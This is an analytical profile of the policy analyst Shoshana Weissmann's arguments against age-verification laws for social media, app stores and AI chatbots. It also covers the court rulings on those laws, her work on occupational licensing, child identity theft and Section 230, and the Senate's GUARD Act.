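The constitutional argument is mostly about anonymity. In R Street Institute's *Age-verification methods, in their current forms, threaten our First Amendment right*, Weissmann starts with a 1958 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama see the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. She also quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who concluded in 1995 that the framers of the Constitution meant to protect anonymous political writing. She argues that some people will keep quiet if they must show identification before they post.

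Supporters of online age checks often compare them to a shop keeping pornography behind a screen. In response, Weissmann cites a federal appeals court, which noted that a screen doesn't make adults give up their anonymity and doesn't create a potentially permanent electronic record.

Most of the cases she cites protect people who spoke or joined a group. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Right to Anonymous Speech, Part 3* praises her series, then takes up the separate question of whether anyone has a right to *receive* speech anonymously. The distinction matters a lot for a pornography site, where most visitors only watch, but less for social media, where users also post.

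Weissmann's other main argument is that the laws would fail strict scrutiny, the test she expected courts to apply. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. She thought the laws would fail because parents can already block apps, set time limits and install filters. Her argument depends on the test, since intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the government to choose the least restrictive option. The best reply is that many parents never use these controls. She partly accepts this, and wants governments to teach parents about the controls.

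### Moving the check to the app store

An app store accountability law makes app stores determine users' ages and obtain parental consent for minors, which puts much of the work on Apple and Google. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, endorsed the idea in 2023. In *No, conscripting the app stores doesn’t solve the problems with age verification*, Withrow and Weissmann (2025) called the idea "just as doomed" as the earlier laws.

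Withrow and Weissmann object that the app store would have to check every customer's age, and that parents would have to approve even a calculator or Bible app. Yet the stores already ban adults-only apps, and a child can reach pornography through the web browser. They also doubt that the laws would do much about laptops, where people often download software from outside a store. Under the Senate version, they add, parents could sue a store over harmful content unless it checked ages, which would make the check compulsory in practice.

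They give little weight to the idea's main attraction, that one check could replace dozens and leave fewer companies holding the mother's documents. They answer that the bills make app developers verify ages too, but a developer could presumably rely on the store's result. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a milder version in which the user enters an age and the device passes an anonymous signal to apps. A child can lie, but this version requires no document or scan, and Lawfare rates it the least threatening option for privacy and speech.

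### The courts

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on pornography sites. Thomas, whom Weissmann had quoted on anonymity, wrote for the majority. He applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the law placed only an "incidental" burden on adults, according to Security Boulevard's *Prove Your Age, Lose Your Privacy* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues dissented, according to AEI, a conservative think tank.

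The *Paxton* ruling was a setback for Weissmann's argument. She had relied on two earlier decisions against a 1998 federal law on sexual material online, and *Paxton* weakens them on that subject. By January 2026, 25 states had age-verification laws for pornography in force.

The majority in *Paxton* built on older cases about obscenity and children (Cato Institute, 2026), but most of what minors see on social media is lawful for them to see. Later in 2025 the Court declined to block a Mississippi law that requires age verification for social media, so the state could keep enforcing it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was "likely unconstitutional", which lends some support to Weissmann's position.

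Trial courts have mostly agreed with her. EFF (2026), the digital rights group Alajaji writes for, found that all seven federal district courts that had heard challenges to state age-verification laws had blocked them. But higher courts can overturn these rulings. A district judge had also blocked the Texas pornography law that the Supreme Court later upheld.

Texas also passed an app store law in 2025, which Reason expected teenagers to get around. A federal judge blocked it that December, about a week before it was to take effect, and Texas appealed. Withrow and Weissmann's prediction held up in the first court to test it, but "doomed" was too confident because higher courts had not yet settled the question.

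In 2026, states could require age checks for pornography, but their power to require them for social media and app stores was still in dispute. American Action Forum's *Protecting Kids Online* describes House and Senate packages that would in effect require age verification on various platforms. Public Knowledge's *Weighing in on the Age Verification Debate* suggests a compromise, with strict checks only where the risk to children is high. That would meet many of Weissmann's objections to checking everyone, but sites that needed parental consent would still have to work out who a child's parent is.

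## Testimony, press work and positions on other technology questions

Weissmann's arguments reached legislators mostly in writing and sometimes through her colleagues' testimony. The only testimony she is known to have signed herself is a written statement on licensing, which she and Dieterle sent to a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee on 12 September 2017, three months after she joined R Street.

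In *Testimony*, Dieterle and Weissmann (2017) supported the Restoring Board Immunity Act, a response to a 2015 Supreme Court decision. The Court had found that North Carolina's dental board broke federal antitrust law, because its members had a stake in the market and the state didn't actively supervise them. Many states reacted by adding oversight without changing the licences themselves. The bill would give a state's boards immunity from antitrust law if the state either supervised them properly or let people challenge licensing rules in court.

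Dieterle and Weissmann preferred the court option. The state would have to name an "important government interest" in health or safety, and judges couldn't accept a hypothetical danger or a reason the board hadn't given when it acted. This standard resembles the judicial engagement that Weissmann had heard Randy Barnett defend in 2012, and the statement cites him. The pair had given up waiting for legislatures, since by one federal count states had fully abolished a licence only eight times in 40 years. The drawback is that judges would have to decide how much training a job needs.

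### Comments to Utah

Weissmann signed two sets of comments on age verification to the Utah Department of Commerce, which drafted the detailed rules under the state's social media laws. The Utah Department of Commerce (2023) had claimed that cheap technology already existed to check ages while protecting privacy. R Street Institute's *Comments on Proposed Rules for the Utah Social Media Regulation Act*, which she filed on 5 February 2024, disputes this with arguments that also appear in her series.

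Weissmann pointed out that the rule exempted career networks but apparently not AllTrails, a hiking app, or Inspire, a forum for people with chronic diseases. She also noted that Governor Cox had banned TikTok from state devices as a security threat, while the rule would have made TikTok collect face scans or identity details from Utahns.

Most residents who commented also opposed the rule, according to Communications Daily's *Utah Social Media Proposed Rules Elicit Privacy, Constitutional Concerns* (2024). Weissmann says she had already written her comments when she learned that Utah was pulling the law under threat of lawsuits, and she submitted them anyway, so they can't have caused the state's decision.

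Utah then passed a revised law, and Weissmann signed a second set for the R Street Institute on 16 September 2024. The new draft rule allowed an age check to mistake at most 3% of minors for adults and at most 10% of adults for minors. She cited government tests in which the best software mistook about 30% of 17-year-olds for adults. That is ten times the limit, but the limit presumably covered minors of all ages, and a 10-year-old is much easier to tell from an adult than a 17-year-old is.

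Her cost estimate is weaker. She multiplied Zion National Park's 5 million annual visitors by 45 cents, the highest estimated price of a check, and concluded that AllTrails might have to pay $2.25 million. But the rule applied only to Utah's roughly 3.5 million residents, and many of Zion's visitors live elsewhere. She herself called the method "ham-handed." Both sets of comments also cite a survey, which they date to 2023, in which over 80% of American companies said they had been hacked, but the September footnote links to a Duke University page from June 2015.

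Her colleagues cited her articles in testimony to state legislatures. *Testimony in Opposition to Missouri HB 2157* (Withrow, 2024) cited two of them, on anonymity and on how long companies keep data. Melvin (2025) cited the whole series in Rhode Island, and Melvin (2026) cited the app store article in Maryland. Both men worked for R Street, so the citations are better evidence of how the institute used her work than of whether legislators found it persuasive.

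### StateScoop and Reason

When Utah passed its first laws limiting minors' use of social media, Weissmann told StateScoop, a news site about technology in state government, that they were well meant but seriously flawed. R Street Institute's *Utah passes laws limiting minors from social media use* reproduces her comments. She predicted that platforms, if they bore the burden of proof, would choose the most accurate checks, meaning identity documents or face scans. Utah's draft rule later listed both, along with a check of phone records. She also objected to the state deciding which hours a child could be online.

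Nick Gillespie of Reason, a libertarian magazine, interviewed Weissmann in early February 2024 about her R Street Institute series. The interview was friendly, and the magazine's introduction compared a recent Senate hearing on child safety to the Spanish Inquisition.

Gillespie asked Weissmann whether social media's harm to minors was beyond dispute, and she said that the evidence was mixed and that children differ. When he asked whether online child exploitation was growing, she said she wasn't sure. Reports were up, she said, and although many were duplicates, there did seem to be some increase.

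Some of her other answers needed follow-up questions that Gillespie did not ask. She said people would have to scan their faces every time they wanted to post, but Utah's draft rule covered checking an account holder's age, not rechecking it at each post. She also repeated her point about viewing without logging in, using Reddit as an example, and said that "none of these laws prevent kids from viewing anything". Viewing without logging in doesn't help a child who wants to use private messages or a group chat. Gillespie offered Pornhub as another example and she agreed, although Texas had already passed a law requiring age checks to view pornography.

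He also raised leaked Facebook research about Instagram and teenage girls' body image. Weissmann replied that girls of her generation had worried about being thin because of magazines and television, and that Instagram now shows a wider range of bodies. She may be right about both, but Instagram could still make some girls feel worse.

Gillespie raised the best challenge almost by accident when he recalled that in the 1990s the government made manufacturers put a device in new televisions so that parents could block programmes, and that nobody used it. Weissmann's alternative to age checks depends on parents using similar controls, and in her comments to Utah that month she called parental filters "widely used". Neither pursued the comparison. Her best answer is probably a point she had just made, that companies should work together on one simple set of controls because the current choice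 can overwhelm parents.

She also said she went to Congress to discuss licensing, and had told an aide to Representative Madison Cawthorn that forcing states to change their licences would raise constitutional problems. She praised Governor Cox's work on licensing but attributed his support for social media limits to "moral panic", though he may have weighed the harms differently.

### Child identity theft

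In *Child Identity Theft Is a Huge Problem. The Solutions Are Simple*, published in The Dispatch, Weissmann explains that thieves can often make up a child's Social Security number instead of stealing one. The government has assigned more than half of the available numbers, so an invented one probably belongs to somebody or will soon go to a newborn or an immigrant. The thief can attach another name to it and use it to borrow money or get a job. Parents rarely check a child's credit report, so the fraud can go on for years.

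The Social Security Administration doesn't check a number's history before issuing it, so a baby can receive one that already has debts or even arrests attached. Weissmann wants Congress to make the agency check first, with help from credit agencies or the FBI, and withhold any number with a record of fraud. This would address fraud committed before the number was issued, but it wouldn't stop a thief who starts using the number later.

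To prevent later fraud, she suggests locking a child's credit file when the agency issues the number, or at least giving parents the option. Lenders usually check an applicant's credit file before they lend, so they should turn the thief down if a lock keeps them from seeing it. However, R Street Institute's *The government doesn’t care if a child’s Social Security number is used for fraud* notes that thieves commonly use a number with a name that doesn't match, and a lock on the child's own file might miss an application in another name. It also wouldn't stop someone from using the number to get a job.

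Weissmann's IRS proposal, probably the easiest of her proposals to defend, would help when someone uses a child's identity to get a job. A Treasury inspector general reported in 2020 that the IRS had failed to identify the parents or guardians of 133,864 children and other dependants who might be victims. The IRS refused to change its practice, because it notifies only people with active tax accounts and children don't have them. Weissmann wants Congress to require the IRS to tell parents. This wouldn't prevent the first misuse, but parents could act much sooner, and the IRS already has the evidence of fraud.

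Reason's *The IRS Is Required To Protect Kids From Identity Theft* (2024) reported her complaints. The House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 5348, the Social Security Child Protection Act of 2025* (2025) puts the number of child victims at about 1.7 million in 2022 and focuses on replacing a child's Social Security number after a theft. The bill would help children whose numbers are already compromised, while most of the changes Weissmann proposes are meant to prevent or limit the damage.

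### Supreme Court hearings and Section 230

Weissmann's database of Supreme Court confirmation hearings runs from Lewis Powell and William Rehnquist in 1971 to Brett Kavanaugh in 2018. She introduced it with a colleague, Anthony Marcum, according to R Street Institute's *From SCOTUS Blog* (2019). Each row of the spreadsheet has one statement, with the year, the nominee, the speaker and the speaker's party. A researcher could use it to count how often a senator brought up a particular legal doctrine.

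In *Supreme Court Confirmation Hearing Transcripts, As Data*, Weissmann openly describes the database's flaws. She pasted in the official transcripts and used formulas to separate the speakers, but didn't correct the tens of thousands of lines of error-filled text. She recommends searching for a single word because broken lines can split a phrase, so any count from the database is likely to be a bit low. The database also covers only senators and nominees, so it presumably leaves out witnesses such as Anita Hill, who testified at Clarence Thomas's hearings.

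She disagreed with conservatives who wanted to repeal Section 230 because they thought platforms censored them. In R Street Institute's *Shoshana Weissmann on Why We Should Keep Section 230*, she argues that repeal would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. The usual argument, which is a strong answer to the censorship complaint, is that a company that could be sued over any user's post would delete more posts, including conservative ones.

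Weissmann's argument is less effective against critics who care about what platforms promote. Stanger (2024), in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, calls for repeal because she thinks the blanket immunity harms children and democracy. Ash Center's *Sunset and Renew* proposes separating companies that only host speech from those that use algorithms to maximise engagement, and making the second group liable for the harm. Weissmann told Gillespie that "algorithms are math", and that even showing posts in order of time is an algorithm. That is a good reply to a ban on all algorithms, but these critics want companies to be liable for the commercial choice to rank posts in a way that keeps people scrolling. She accepted that YouTube shouldn't recommend innocent videos of young girls to adults who watch them for the wrong reasons.

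### Artificial intelligence

Weissmann has said little about AI on the record. She was a guest on the Project Liberal podcast in October 2024, and R Street Institute's *The Future of Online Speech* lists AI regulation, intellectual property and calls to pause development among the episode's topics, but does not give her answers. R Street Institute's *Occupational Licensing* lists the episode under AI and seven other subjects, including "Healthier Communities".

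Weissmann warned against recklessly limiting how AI develops in a radio discussion, American Viewpoints' *Should Artificial Intelligence Excite Or Frighten Us?*, according to an undated summary. This is the clearest indication of her view on AI. She doesn't appear to have published a position on chatbots, liability for AI companies, licensing AI developers or the risk of catastrophe. Her dislike of florist licences doesn't establish what she would think of licensing companies that train very powerful models.

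Weissmann's R Street colleague Adam Thierer, a senior fellow, has been more specific. He predicted a "crazy-quilt" of conflicting state chatbot policies in 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*. Weissmann may or may not share his view.

### The GUARD Act

The dispute over age checks has spread to AI. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes legislators for applying their approach to social media to chatbots. The main example in Congress is the GUARD Act, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require age verification for AI chatbots and bar minors from AI companions.

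The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 around the end of April 2026, though some members who voted for it had reservations. Brown (2026), in *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids Could Usher in Widespread ID Checks*, reports that Alex Padilla was worried about privacy and that Ted Cruz wanted revisions. Critics mostly describe an earlier text, which was broader than Hawley's substitute, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026).

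| | Earlier text | Hawley's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Anyone using an AI chatbot | Anyone using an AI companion |
| What counts as a companion | A system with human-like responses, designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, and either shows attachment, responds to emotional disclosures or keeps up a persona |
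| Reminders that it isn't human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Sexual content offence | Offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of drawing minors into it | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in it or shows it to them |

Under the substitute, companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the users proved they were adults. A bank's or app store's record would count as proof if it came from an identity document, but entering a birth date would not. Companies could be fined up to $250,000 per violation, and the same maximum would apply to chatbots that push minors towards suicide or violence.

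Supporters argue that companion chatbots expose children to sexual content, grooming and self-harm, and exploit their emotional immaturity. They have a stronger case than they did with social media, because the company's own product produces the harmful words, while the worst harm on social media usually comes from other users. Hawley told Cruz that the bill stops chatbots from pushing sexual material or self-harm on minors. The bill would do that, but both versions would also ban minors from companions that don't push either one.

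R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, an unsigned article from before the vote, accepts that some chatbots have encouraged troubled young people to kill themselves. R Street still opposes the bill because it thinks courts would strike it down and that every chatbot user would have to provide an identity document or face scan. The article also cites a Pew survey in which more teenagers said chatbots had a good effect on their lives than a bad one.

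The substitute partly addresses this, since someone who only wants help with algebra wouldn't need to prove their age. But the boundary between a general chatbot and a companion is still unclear. A chatbot might become a companion when a lonely 16-year-old starts telling it about her feelings every night, so a cautious company might check everyone's age.

The bill does avoid one problem that Weissmann found in the social media laws. Nobody would have to work out who a child's parent is, because parents couldn't consent. R Street objects to denying parents that choice, and would rather have the government teach families about chatbots. It supports an Idaho law on AI lessons in schools and a House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission write a guide to companions. These measures might help parents who are already paying attention, but they would do less for a teenager whose parents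 don't know that the companion exists.
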